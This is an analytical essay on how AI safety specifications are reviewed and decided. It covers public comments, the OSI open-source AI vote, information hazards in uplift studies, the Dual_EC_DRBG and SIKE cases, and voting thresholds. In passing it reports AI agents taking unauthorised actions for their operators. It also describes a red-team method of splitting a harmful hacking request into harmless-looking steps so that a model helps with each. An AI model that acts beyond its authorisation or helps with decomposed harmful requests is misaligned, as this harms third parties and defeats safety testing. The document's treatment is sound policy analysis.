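The best protection against false comments is to weigh the reasons given and ignore how many people give them, so that a million copies of a bad argument count no more than one. US law already allows this, since the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require agencies to consider the volume of comments (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*). The 115 former EPA regulators in a survey cited by Tran and colleagues valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

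This approach favours people who know how to write such a comment. An illustrator who writes that AI has taken half her work gives an agency relevant evidence, but staff looking for technical recommendations may file her comment under general opposition. The number of similar letters can also help an agency judge how common a harm is, although a survey would give a better estimate than counting whoever chose to write.

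AI could help with part of this problem, which is a reason not to ban machine-written comments. *Whose Voice Counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) reports an experiment in which people wrote comments with and without a language model. Comments written with the model received higher quality ratings, whatever the writer's education. But using the model didn't improve participants' understanding of the policy, so some may have submitted polished arguments they couldn't have defended.

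Using a language model to write a comment may also change what people ask for. Spangher and colleagues had language models comment on proposed rules and compared the results with real comments. The models' feedback was more general, and for most models it agreed least with comments from labour unions. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person didn't remove the skew. A union member is therefore likely to get a comment closer to her own views if she starts with her complaint and asks for help with the wording than if she asks the model what is wrong with the rule.

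### The vote on the Open Source AI Definition

Weighing reasons gives the reviewer a lot of discretion, so some organisers prefer to count votes. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, tried this when it wrote a definition of open-source AI. The most disputed question was whether developers had to release their training data for a system to qualify.

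Early in 2024, four working groups examined Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia and OpenCV, one system each. Members voted on which components a person would need in order to use, study, modify and share the system. The organisers combined the votes, and training data didn't score highly enough to become a requirement. Critics later disputed the counting on OSI's public forum, arguing that the totals hid strong support for including the data.

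An invented example shows how that can happen. Ten people vote on which components are necessary for each of the four freedoms. All ten think the model's parameters are necessary for every freedom, giving the parameters 40 votes. All ten also think training data is necessary to study and modify the system, but not to use or share it, giving the data 20. A ranking by total votes puts training data far below the parameters, even though every voter believes that without the data, people would lose two of the four freedoms the definition is meant to guarantee.

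The votes informed the drafts but didn't bind OSI. After further drafts and public comments, its board approved version 1.0, which OSI published on 28 October 2024. This version requires developers to release the code, the parameters, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not the data itself. OSI argued that privacy and copyright law prevent developers from sharing some data, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would have excluded useful systems.

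The board had a defensible reason for its decision and could have made it without a vote. But because OSI had held votes, many participants judged the decision by whether it matched the votes. The organisers could have avoided much of the argument by announcing in advance how they would count the votes and that the board would make the final decision. Even a perfect count would have recorded only the views of people who had joined the groups.

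### Industry influence and industry knowledge

Critics of the EU process argue that companies can use their resources to shape technical standards in their own interests. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw want the European Commission to preside over politically contested digital standards instead, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The usual reply is that companies know things nobody else does, because they have trained the models, run the tests and seen what fails. Without them, a committee might write a requirement that no auditor could check.

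Tran and colleagues found that, at equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. If comments were the main way companies turned their technical knowledge into influence, we would expect business comments to contain more evidence than others. The researchers found little support for the theory that companies use public comments alone to overwhelm regulators with technical information.

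But citations are an imperfect measure of knowledge. A company that describes an unpublished test of its own model may tell a regulator something new without citing anything. Tran and colleagues also left out reports attached to comments, and companies can also reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress. Still, their results suggest that regulators who want evidence they can check will often find more of it in comments from universities and charities.

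The argument from knowledge is convincing on questions of fact, such as how long a test takes or how often a safeguard fails. It is much weaker on questions such as how much risk the public should accept, because a company's engineers have no special authority on them and its shareholders have an interest in the answer. SIIA's objection to risk thresholds in NIST's draft combined both kinds of question. Developers of open models know how little control they have after release, but that doesn't settle whether they should set a limit before release.

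Companies may also withhold the knowledge that makes them worth consulting. IFP found that developers of the most advanced models tended to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks in their recommendations for the AI Action Plan. An agency that wants to know how often a safeguard fails therefore has to ask for the test results directly, and may need legal power to get them.

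## Reviewing safety-critical text in public

An agency that obtains a developer's test results may be unable to publish them safely. Some results are information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. Specifications and comments on them can also contain such information.

NIST faces this problem with SP 2400-801, its draft on evaluating AI-driven uplift, which it opened for 90 days of public comment on 24 November 2026. As Paskov, Wei and colleagues explain in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, researchers measure uplift by comparing how well people perform with an AI system and under a status quo, usually in a randomised trial. For example, one group might attempt a task with an AI model while the other attempts the same task with ordinary web searches.

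Many useful comments on such methods contain nothing dangerous. Suppose a guideline told developers to raise an alarm if a new model increased people's success rate by more than 5 percentage points over the status quo. If the status quo always included the previous model, five models in a row could each add 4 points, for a total of 20, without triggering the alarm. A statistician could publish that objection anywhere, and could suggest keeping the same baseline to solve the problem.

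### When a comment would help an attacker

Other comments are harder to make in public. Suppose a virologist notices that a proposed test covers three stages of a dangerous process, while most real attempts fail at a fourth. If the virologist explains this in a public comment, NIST could use it to improve the test, but an attacker could use it to decide what to work on. If the virologist writes only that the test misses an important stage, neither NIST nor the attacker learns much.

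Reviewers can sometimes avoid revealing hazardous details by describing a danger in general terms. In its March 2025 comment on NIST AI 800-1, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected to the advice on "close-match" tests, which closely resemble the dangerous task. NIST had written that organisations typically find safer substitutes valuable. Without describing an experiment, the center argued that NIST should recommend against close-match tests on pathogens altogether, because the tests could cause accidents and the written protocols could guide misuse.

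The center had also recognized that developers might carry out risky experiments if they felt pressure to prove that a model's answer really was dangerous. Secrecy wouldn't solve this problem, because a guideline can cause harm through the work it encourages even if an attacker would learn nothing from reading it. Public review is a good way to find that kind of mistake.

How much a text helps an attacker depends on what the attacker could already find. NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems concentrates on attacks against AI agents and is based on an extensive literature review, conversations with experts and NIST's own research. An attacker can read most of the same literature, while defenders gain common names for the attacks and a list of countermeasures. A document that described an unpublished attack on a product in use would help attackers more.

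A commenter also has to consider who might later obtain the comment under the Freedom of Information Act. The act exempts classified and confidential commercial information, so a company can often keep its test results private. A university virologist's warning may not fall under either exemption.

The US Navy faced a similar gap when a resident near Puget Sound requested maps showing how far explosions at an ammunition depot would reach. The Navy refused, partly because the maps could help an attacker. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption the Navy relied on covered only personnel matters, but left open whether another exemption applied. An agency therefore can't safely promise to keep every dangerous comment secret. Anyone with a hazardous comment on SP 2400-801 should ask NIST how to send it before putting the details in writing.

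### Evidence that only developers hold

Outsiders can often see that a threshold is ambiguous, or that it doesn't follow from the reasons given for it. They usually can't tell whether a model has already crossed it, or how often a safeguard fails, because the developers have the models and the test results.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had much more access than most outsiders get. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, its staff worked inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic gave them extensive internal data but could redact anything that wasn't public. It redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to the German translation of METR's report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI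 developers.

METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal given the stakes. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another group with the same access might have reached a different conclusion, and readers of the published report have no way to check.

Developers also keep evidence from one another. OpenAI disclosed in *People must remain in control of the future* that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security. It complained that it increasingly had to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. OpenAI has since published data on its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, even though it considered the data competitively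 sensitive. It hopes the industry will use the data to set shared thresholds.

A longer comment period won't bring out this evidence, because a developer can mention only the results that favour its position, and other commenters may not know that there are others.

### Review that lags behind the technology

The second draft of AI 800-1 came 173 days after the first. If SP 2400-801 moves at the same pace, its second draft will appear in mid-May 2027. By then, developers may have replaced their current models, and people in the comparison group of an uplift study may be using tools that were new when NIST wrote the draft.

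Some parts of a specification go out of date much faster than others. Advice to assign people randomly to groups should still be sound in ten years, but a list of suitable test questions may be useless in one, especially if a new model can answer all of them. An agency can partly address this by putting the methods in the main text and the short-lived material in an appendix that it revises more often.

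Encryption is one area where a timetable already needs to change. In November 2024, NIST published a draft schedule under which organisations would stop using encryption methods vulnerable to quantum computers by 2035. On 3 December 2026, NIST announced that it would set a more aggressive schedule because of rapid advances in AI and quantum computing, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. NIST gave no new dates, so a hospital that had planned its replacements around 2035 knows it should move sooner but can't tell by how much.

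### The review of the October 2026 incident practices

NIST moved faster with its guidance on incidents in which an AI agent does something its operator didn't intend. It published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agencies labelled it version 1.0.

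The public had some chance to contribute before the agencies finished writing. On 14 May, more than 400 people from government, industry, academia and other groups attended a workshop on managing AI incidents, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). They discussed existing practices and gaps in preparation, which is different from checking the wording of a draft. NIST announced its report on the workshop on 2 November, 17 days after it published the practices.

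The agencies do not appear to have opened a draft of the practices for public comment. ExecutiveGov reported that the consortium group that gave feedback, Task Group 8, works on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. The group was meant for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Those organisations know most about how such incidents happen and may have been more willing to discuss their own failures in private.

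Secrecy is a weak explanation for the lack of a comment period, because the agencies marked the final document as one that anybody may share. Even if they removed sensitive details from an earlier draft, they could have released the final wording as a draft for comment just as safely.

Speed is a better reason for not opening the text to public comment. If the agencies had opened it for 90 days on 16 October, comments would have closed on 14 January 2027, and developers would have had no official version to work from in the meantime. In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted about 30 disclosures of unauthorised actions by agents at four AI companies between July and October.

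The same article contains an objection that a wider review might have raised earlier. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but by the executive's count, about half of the incidents affected someone else. The executive's company has an interest in security spending, and the practices do include coordinating with affected parties. Still, Task Group 8 was not for the organisations most likely to ask what a victim should do.

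The agencies could still take comments on version 1.0 and use them in the next version. NIST also plans to set up a community of interest on AI incidents to inform future publications, which should give outsiders another way to contribute.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and harm that a correction can't undo

Even if an agency restores a deleted sentence within a day, it can't always undo what people did while the sentence was missing. A developer that releases a model's weights because of a mistaken guideline can't recall the copies. Similarly, someone can record an encrypted message today and read it years later if the encryption turns out to be weak.

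Computers create encryption keys from random numbers, and anyone who can predict those numbers can read the encrypted messages. In June 2006, NIST published a standard containing four ways to generate such numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where it is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to recover the number from the result. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number, *s*, and outputs all but 16 bits of one coordinate of the result. It then multiplies P by *s* to get its next secret number.

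NIST's standard listed both points without explaining where Q came from. Suppose the person who chose them knew a number *d* such that P = *d*Q. That person could take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits to recover *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives *d* × *s*Q = *s* × *d*Q = *s*P, which reveals the next secret number. The person could then predict all of the generator's later output.

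Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this weakness at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They didn't accuse anyone of knowing *d*, and they had no way to prove that anyone did. NIST kept the generator in the standard and didn't advise people to stop using it until September 2013, after newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. The reports drew on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the agency. NIST published a revised standard without the generator in 2015.

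NIST asked a panel of outside experts to examine how it developed its cryptographic standards. In 2014, the panel concluded that NIST had depended too heavily on the NSA and needed more cryptographers of its own. It recommended that NIST continue to seek the NSA's advice but be able to assess it and reject it when necessary.

Records released by NIST show that the problem began before outsiders saw the standard. In October 2004, the NIST cryptographer John Kelsey asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who was working on the draft, replied that it was essentially a public key for some random private key. An eavesdropper would need a private key of that kind. Johnson added that the NSA had rejected generating Q in another way and that he wasn't allowed to discuss this publicly.

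The standard let users generate their own points, but only those who knew about the danger had a reason to do so. That option also did not make every product safe. Juniper Networks used the generator in its firewalls with a different Q. In 2012, an intruder secretly replaced that Q, and Juniper did not disclose the unauthorised code until December 2015. Anyone who knew the corresponding *d* and had recorded traffic in those years could still read it after Juniper repaired the firewalls.

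### SIKE and the conditions for useful open review

Researchers caught a different flaw before it reached a standard. In 2016, NIST invited cryptographers everywhere to submit encryption methods that could resist quantum computers and to attack one another's submissions. On 5 July 2022, NIST chose its first four methods and kept four others, including SIKE, for further study.

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack on SIKE 25 days later. SIKE let two people agree on a secret by following hidden paths between elliptic curves, but the method required each person to publish some extra information. Castryck and Decru used that information and a 1997 theorem to find the hidden path. Their program recovered a key for the smallest proposed version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure, and NIST never standardised it.

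The two warnings required very different responses from NIST. Anyone could run Castryck and Decru's program and see that SIKE had failed, but Shumow and Ferguson could show only that Dual_EC_DRBG might have a secret key, because the people who knew where Q came from had not disclosed it. NIST could have settled the matter by requiring an explanation or by replacing Q with a point that anyone could check, without first determining whether the NSA had done something wrong.

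The burden of proof also differed. SIKE was still a candidate, so NIST could drop it by taking no further action. Dual_EC_DRBG was already part of a standard, so its critics had to persuade NIST to act. They could win attention, but NIST had no duty to answer them. Other cryptographers also had strong reasons to attack SIKE, including their reputations and a $50,000 prize from Microsoft for breaking a small version of it.

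SIKE was only a partial success for open review. Cryptographers had studied the method behind it for 11 years before Castryck and Decru found the attack, and NIST had advanced SIKE to the next round less than a month earlier. Reviewers would almost certainly have missed the flaw in a 90-day comment period. In a 2019 experiment, Google and Cloudflare sensibly used SIKE alongside an established encryption method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

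AI specifications are harder to test this way. A cryptographer can attack a published method with a laptop, but checking a threshold for dangerous capabilities may require a model that its developer hasn't released. Publishing an attack on an encryption candidate that few people use is also much safer than publishing a working way around the safeguards of a model with millions of users.

### Remedies and their drawbacks

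An agency can publish the main text of a specification and put the dangerous details in a restricted annex. For example, a public guideline on uplift could explain how to choose participants and analyse results, and the annex could contain the biological tasks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something similar for the attack that nuclear plant guards must be able to defeat. Its public rule describes the attackers in general terms, and restricted documents give details such as their weapons.

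But the annex may contain the most important decisions, and the people with access to it may be those who would pay for a stricter rule. In 2006, GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the nuclear commission's staff had let the nuclear industry comment on a draft and had then removed some weapons from it after the industry objected. GAO concluded that this made it look as though staff had based the changes on what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, rather than on the threat itself. An annex also collects hazardous information in one place, so the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked NIST to add that developers should protect such information with appropriate cybersecurity.

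Another option is to let reviewers with security clearances see what the public can't. The US government already has people who could do this for AI. According to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, NIST's AI center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators could see what the models could do. The center's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also allow testing in classified settings.

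Cleared reviewers may be unable to tell the public why they disagree with a decision, and the government chooses them. A small panel can also miss problems that an outsider would notice. Castryck and Decru worked in Belgium, and a US agency looking for cleared reviewers would probably not have found them. An agency could reduce these problems by including reviewers from outside the government and the AI industry, and by publishing how many reviewers opposed the final text.

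Agencies can also publish summaries of the comments they withhold. A summary might read, "One comment identified a missing stage in the biological test, and we added it." Other commenters would then know that someone had raised the problem, but not which stage was missing. METR used a similar method in its report on Anthropic, which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

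Readers still can't check whether a summary of withheld comments is fair. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director confirmed that US AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect the security of some encryption now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they did not identify the affected systems, but concluded with the companies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Biometric Update reported that the next day, after reviewing research by Anthropic, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its newer, quantum-resistant standards. The three agencies had good reason not to point attackers to a weak system. But anyone who runs an older system has to take their assessment on trust, and one of them, the NSA, supplied Dual_EC_DRBG. When an agency withholds comments, it could at least let each sender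 approve the summary and publish a note if they disagree.

An expiry date would help with text that goes out of date. If a threshold lapsed after 12 months, the agency would have to review it, and its supporters would have to show that it still made sense. But opponents of a safeguard could then remove it by blocking its renewal. A busy agency might also renew everything without reading it, or miss the deadline.

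The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave companies legal protection when they shared information about cyberattacks with the government and one another. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress didn't revive it until 12 November, even though it had wide support. An agency could avoid such a gap by keeping the old text in force until it decides, but it would then be under less pressure to decide on time.

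For urgent problems, an organisation can change the text first and review the change fully later. The National Fire Protection Association, a non-profit that writes many US fire codes, calls such a change a tentative interim amendment. The public can comment, but the process is much shorter than for a new edition. Three-quarters of the responsible committee's voting members must agree that the amendment is technically sound, and the same share must agree that it is urgent. The amendment lasts only until the next edition. The association automatically treats it as a proposal for that edition, so it goes through the full process.

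In February 2003, a fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island killed 100 people. That summer, the National Fire Protection Association used interim amendments to require sprinklers in new nightclubs and in existing ones that held more than 100 people. It kept the requirements in the next edition of its Life Safety Code, in 2006.

The full review may come too late to test an urgent amendment properly. Once nightclub owners have paid for sprinklers, few of them gain from reversing the rule. The delay matters more when an urgent amendment removes a protection, because a model released before the full review six months later can't be recalled. An AI specification could allow urgent amendments only when they add protections, but those can do damage too. If a company hurriedly told its models to refuse all detailed questions about a virus, doctors might lose useful help during an outbreak.

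## The decision rules compared on one proposal

Suppose an AI specification requires developers to run two tests before releasing a model. In the longer test, which takes two weeks, staff split a harmful hacking request into harmless-looking steps and check whether the model helps with each one. The shorter test is automated and sends the whole request in a single message. Someone proposes dropping the longer test because the shorter one also covers hacking.

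Of 30 voters, 20 support the proposal, eight oppose it and two abstain. Six of the opponents point out that a model might refuse a complete request but help with its separate parts, which the shorter test would miss. The other two write only that dropping a safety test would send the wrong signal.

| Rule | How the rule applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ISO-type ballot | 71% of counted votes in favour, 29% against, with a limit of 25% against | The test stays |
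| The same ballot without the two votes that lack technical reasons | 77% in favour, 23% against | The test goes |
| Rough consensus | Depends on whether the group has dealt with the point about split requests | The test stays until it has |
| Two-thirds of all maintainers | 20 of 30 in favour | The test goes |
| Single leader | The leader's own judgement | Either |

### The same objections under each rule

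ISO and IEC also require two-thirds in favour, but if all 30 voters are active members of the committee, the limit on negative votes is stricter, because it amounts to requiring 75% in favour. Officials would have to discard both unexplained votes to change the result, since discarding only one would leave seven votes against out of 27, or 26%. If either of those voters had copied the point about split requests onto the ballot form, the test would have stayed.

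The six opponents who gave a good reason could still lose. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a committee can't make technical changes to a final draft that has passed, and it marks any comments "noted for future consideration". The committee wouldn't consider the opponents' objection until the next review of the standard, even if everyone agreed with it. If the draft failed, the committee could put a modified version to another vote, cancel the project, or publish the text as a Technical Specification, which doesn't have the status of a full standard.

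In a rough consensus process, the 20 supporters would have to answer the objection before the text could advance. They could run the shorter test with split requests and show that it catches the same models, or they could admit that it misses some and argue that the gap isn't worth two weeks of work. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus*, accepts the second kind of answer, so a chair could declare rough consensus to drop the test even though everyone agreed that this left a gap. Engineers often make such trade-offs, but here the people who bear the risk may not be on the mailing list.

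Resnick rejects two easier ways of ending the argument. If the six opponents got tired and gave up, the group would still have to answer their objection. The supporters also couldn't get the opponents to stop objecting by promising to drop their own objection to another proposal, because the group would then have two unanswered objections instead of one.

For the maintainers' vote, the table uses the Model Context Protocol project's threshold for changes to its governance rules, which is two-thirds of all Core Maintainers. The proposal passes with exactly the 20 votes it needs out of 30. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, so the proposal would fail if one supporter missed the meeting. The opponents' reasons don't affect the count, although they might have changed some votes beforehand.

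A single leader could keep the test because one opponent was convincing, or drop it against the advice of all 30. The Model Context Protocol project expects its Lead Maintainers to publicly explain their reasoning, which would at least show whether they had understood the point about split requests.

### How sure the deciders should be

Whoever decides also has to consider how bad a mistake would be. Let *B* be the benefit of accepting a good proposal, *H* the harm of accepting a bad one, and *p* the probability that this proposal is good. Accepting it has an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*, while keeping the current text has neither. They should therefore accept it only if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

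If dropping a needless test saves $1 million and dropping a necessary one costs $9 million, the group should drop a test only when it is more than 90% sure that the test is needless. If it were only 80% sure, the expected saving would be $0.8 million and the expected cost $1.8 million.

Doctors can use the same formula to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, trace it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it in the equivalent form 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). They explain that few doctors use it, partly because the thresholds it produces often seem implausible.

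They also warn against counting the same risk twice. Suppose dropping a necessary test leads to a $90 million incident one time in ten. The average harm, *H*, is then $9 million, and *p* should be the probability that the test is unnecessary. If the group instead set *p* to the probability that no incident would happen, it would count the one-in-ten chance in both *p* and *H*, and the proposal would look much safer than it is.

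People can agree on the probability and still disagree about the proposal. Someone who thinks the harm is nine times the benefit will reject it at 80%, while someone who thinks the harm is only three times the benefit has a threshold of 75% and will accept it. More testing won't settle that disagreement, because it is about how much harm to risk for a given benefit.

If the disagreement is about the facts, the group doesn't have to decide immediately. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes two thresholds for the probability of disease, between which it is better for a doctor to order another test before deciding on treatment. In the hacking example, running the shorter test on split requests might take a day and settle most of the argument. Rough consensus encourages this kind of testing because supporters need to answer the objection, whereas in a ballot they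 need only enough votes.

### Nine reviewers and their mistakes

A group needs to know how often its reviewers are right before it can turn their votes into a probability that a proposal is good, so a vote of 71% in favour doesn't mean a 71% chance that the proposal is good.

The last column below shows the net gain, in units of *B*, from putting 100 good and 100 bad proposals through each rule when *H* is nine times *B*. The calculation is for nine hypothetical reviewers who each judge correctly 70% of the time, whether a proposal is good or bad, and who make their mistakes independently.

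| Votes needed | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer deciding alone | 70% | 30% | −200 |
| 5 of 9 | 90% | 10% | +1 |
| 6 of 9 | 73% | 2.5% | +50 |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 0.4% | +42 |
| 9 of 9 | 4% | 0.002% | +4 |

Nine members deciding by simple majority are much more reliable than any one of them. The French mathematician Condorcet proved in 1785 that adding voters makes the majority more reliable whenever voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

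Even so, the good proposals that a simple majority approves barely make up for the bad ones, because one bad proposal does as much harm as nine good ones do good. The best threshold is six of the nine votes. When the reviewers split six to three, the chance that the proposal is good is about 93%, so the group can reach the 90% certainty it needs with only two-thirds of the votes. When they split five to four, the chance is only 70%.

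The best threshold also depends on the share of proposals that are bad. If only one in five were good, a proposal with six votes would have a 76% chance of being good, and the group should require seven. *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984) derives the best majority from the same inputs: the initial bias towards the status quo, the reviewers' ability and the size of the group. A project whose sponsors filter out weak proposals can therefore use a lower threshold at the final vote, but only if the sponsors remove bad proposals rather than unpopular ones.

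Setting the threshold too high can also make people vote dishonestly. Suppose all nine reviewers must agree, and one thinks the proposal is bad. Her vote matters only if the other eight vote yes. If they are voting honestly, eight opinions against one mean a 99.7% chance that the proposal is good, so she should vote yes despite her doubts. But if everyone reasons like this, the group can approve a bad proposal unanimously without learning what any of them thought.

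*Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?* (Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich, 2002) proves that when every vote counts equally, it is rational for everyone to vote honestly only if the group has chosen the best threshold. The model assumes that everyone wants the same outcome and calculates carefully. Reviewers seldom calculate this way, but many people drop an objection when everyone else seems happy. Asking reviewers to write down their judgement before they see anyone else's would preserve some of the information lost when objections are dropped.

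### Reviewers who share a source or an employer

The figures in the table depend heavily on the reviewers judging independently. If all nine reviewers follow the same test report from a developer, and the report is right 70% of the time, they will accept 70% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones whatever threshold they use. They will also be unanimous every time, which would look like overwhelming evidence.

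Sharing an employer can have a similar effect. Suppose the nine reviewers come from three companies, and the three from each company always vote together. The group then has only three independent opinions, and two companies are enough to reach six votes. The group accepts 78% of good proposals but also 22% of bad ones, compared with 2.5% when the reviewers were independent. The net gain falls from +50 to −116. Requiring seven votes would then be better, because all three companies would have to agree.

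A secret ballot stops reviewers from copying one another, but it doesn't make their votes independent in this sense, because they may still have read the same misleading report or learned the same methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a large group can't be more reliable than its shared evidence. If that evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, adding a thousand reviewers who rely on it won't help in those cases.

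Discussion makes reviewers' opinions more alike, but it can improve the decision by spreading information. In the hacking example, the 20 supporters may have read only the proposal's summary, while the six opponents have compared what the two tests do. Telling the supporters about split requests would make the group's opinions less varied but improve its understanding of the proposal.

A group can limit how many seats one employer's staff may hold, as Python does for its Steering Council. It should also check where reviewers got their evidence, because reviewers from nine companies can all rely on the same report. Adding two reviewers who run their own tests might help more than adding ten who read the developer's results.

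### When the leader knows more

Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich give an example in which one member of a committee of three is always right and the other two are each right more than half the time. If the other two are each right 70% of the time, they will both be wrong and outvote the expert in 9% of cases, so the committee would do better to let the expert decide.

When reviewers differ in ability, the best rule gives more weight to the more reliable ones. Under Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich's formula, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time should have about 2.6 times the weight of one who is right 70% of the time. The formula is hard to apply to an AI specification because reviewers seldom have a long record of decisions that later proved right or wrong.

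By the same arithmetic, with *H* nine times *B*, a leader who is right 90% of the time and simply follows that judgement does about as well as a simple majority of the nine independent reviewers. To match the six-vote rule, the leader would have to be right about 95% of the time. That is possible for someone who has run an unreleased model and seen it fail. A leader who also reads the reviewers' comments before deciding should do better than one who relies only on private knowledge.

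Knowing more doesn't help if the leader has different interests from everyone else. Suppose a company would gain the whole $1 million from dropping the test but bear only $2 million of the $9 million harm, while its customers and strangers bore the rest. The company would need to be only 2/(2 + 1), or 67%, sure that the test was needless to drop it, instead of 90%. An honest chief executive who was 80% sure would therefore drop the test, even though keeping it would be better for everyone together.

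### Different bars for loosening and tightening

Specifications often have a single threshold for all changes. A high threshold stops a group from weakening a strong rule, which is why it is considered cautious, but it also stops the group from strengthening a weak one.

A different group might have 20 voters who want the longer test, eight who don't and two who abstain. In an ISO-type ballot, whether this group ended up with the test would depend on the first draft. The eight couldn't remove the test if the draft already required it, but the 20 couldn't add it if the draft left it out, because 29% of the counted votes would be against them.

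The formula for the acceptance threshold gives a different threshold for each change. The group should remove the test only if it is more than 90% sure that the test is needless. For adding the test, the benefit is the $9 million of harm it may prevent and the cost is the $1 million the developers may waste, so the group needs only a 10% chance that the test is necessary. Both thresholds lead to the same policy of having the test unless the group is more than 90% sure that it is needless.

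With the nine independent reviewers, this means six votes to remove the test and four to add it. The result then doesn't depend on whether the starting text includes the test. If four reviewers think the test is necessary and five don't, the group will add it if it is missing and keep it if it is there. If both changes needed six votes, this group could neither add the test nor remove it. The two thresholds must add up to more than nine, or the same nine reviewers could add the test at one meeting and remove it at the next.

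Many participants would find it hard to accept that four people could impose a rule on the other five. A practical objection is that the delays from new tests add up, even if each test is worth its own delay. Twenty-six two-week tests run one after another would delay a model by a year. Before adding a test, the group should therefore consider the total delay from the new and existing tests together.

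The nearest equivalent in the processes described earlier is in the Model Context Protocol's *Working Group Charter Template*, which sets a higher threshold for changing a working group's scope. But that threshold depends on what is being changed, not on whether the change makes a rule stricter.

It can be hard to tell whether a change loosens or tightens a specification. Replacing the longer hacking test with one that covers more kinds of attack, but not split requests, would do both. Defining "release" to exclude previews for a few thousand customers would let developers skip every test for those previews, though it might look like a clarification. OpenAI's change to its rule on side effects gave users more control but other people less protection.

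If tightenings and loosenings have different thresholds, people will argue over how to label a proposal. One with five votes out of nine would pass as a tightening and fail as a loosening, so whoever chose the label would decide the result. Someone with no stake in the proposal should choose it. The Model Context Protocol project sends working-group disputes to a Core Maintainer from an uninvolved organisation, and the same rule would work here.

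Splitting a mixed proposal into two votes helps in some cases. The group could vote first on adding the new hacking test and then on removing the old one. But some members may want the new test only as a replacement, and two separate votes could leave developers with both. The group could instead treat a proposal as a loosening if it would exempt any model from a check it now has to pass. This rule would be fairly easy to apply, but it would also make it harder to replace an old test with a better one.

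### Buchanan and Tullock's two costs

So far, the calculations for the nine reviewers have assumed that everyone wants the same thing and that people disagree because some of them are mistaken. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, assumes instead that people have different interests and each wants protection from the others.

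*The Calculus of Consent* asks what share of a group a rational person would want to require for a decision, before knowing which decisions would come up. Requiring more people to agree reduces the harm that person can expect from being overruled, which reaches zero when everyone has a veto, but it increases the time and effort of reaching agreement. The best rule minimizes the total of the two.

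Buchanan and Tullock expected the second cost to rise very steeply near unanimity. If a proposal needs 20 votes out of 30 and one member demands a favour for theirs, the others can seek another member's vote instead. If it needs all 30, no member can be replaced, and the most stubborn can demand the most. In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they treated these costs as the only rational economic reason to accept less than unanimity.

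In the reviewer table, which leaves out the cost of reaching agreement, moving from five votes to six improved the result by 49 units over 200 proposals, or about a quarter of *B* per proposal. If dropping a needless test saves $1 million, requiring the sixth vote is worthwhile as long as it adds less than about $245,000 per proposal in meetings and delay. This added cost includes the delay to good proposals, which can be the larger part.

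Buchanan and Tullock thought people would rationally want different thresholds for different kinds of decision, with near-unanimity for those that could seriously harm them, and saw nothing special about 51%. Their example was local land-use rules, where changing what an owner may do with a property could require nearly all the neighbours to agree. According to *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority*, Rae showed in 1969 that a simple majority is best when the situation is symmetric between the two sides. Dropping a test is not symmetric when it saves $1 million but may allow a $9 million loss.

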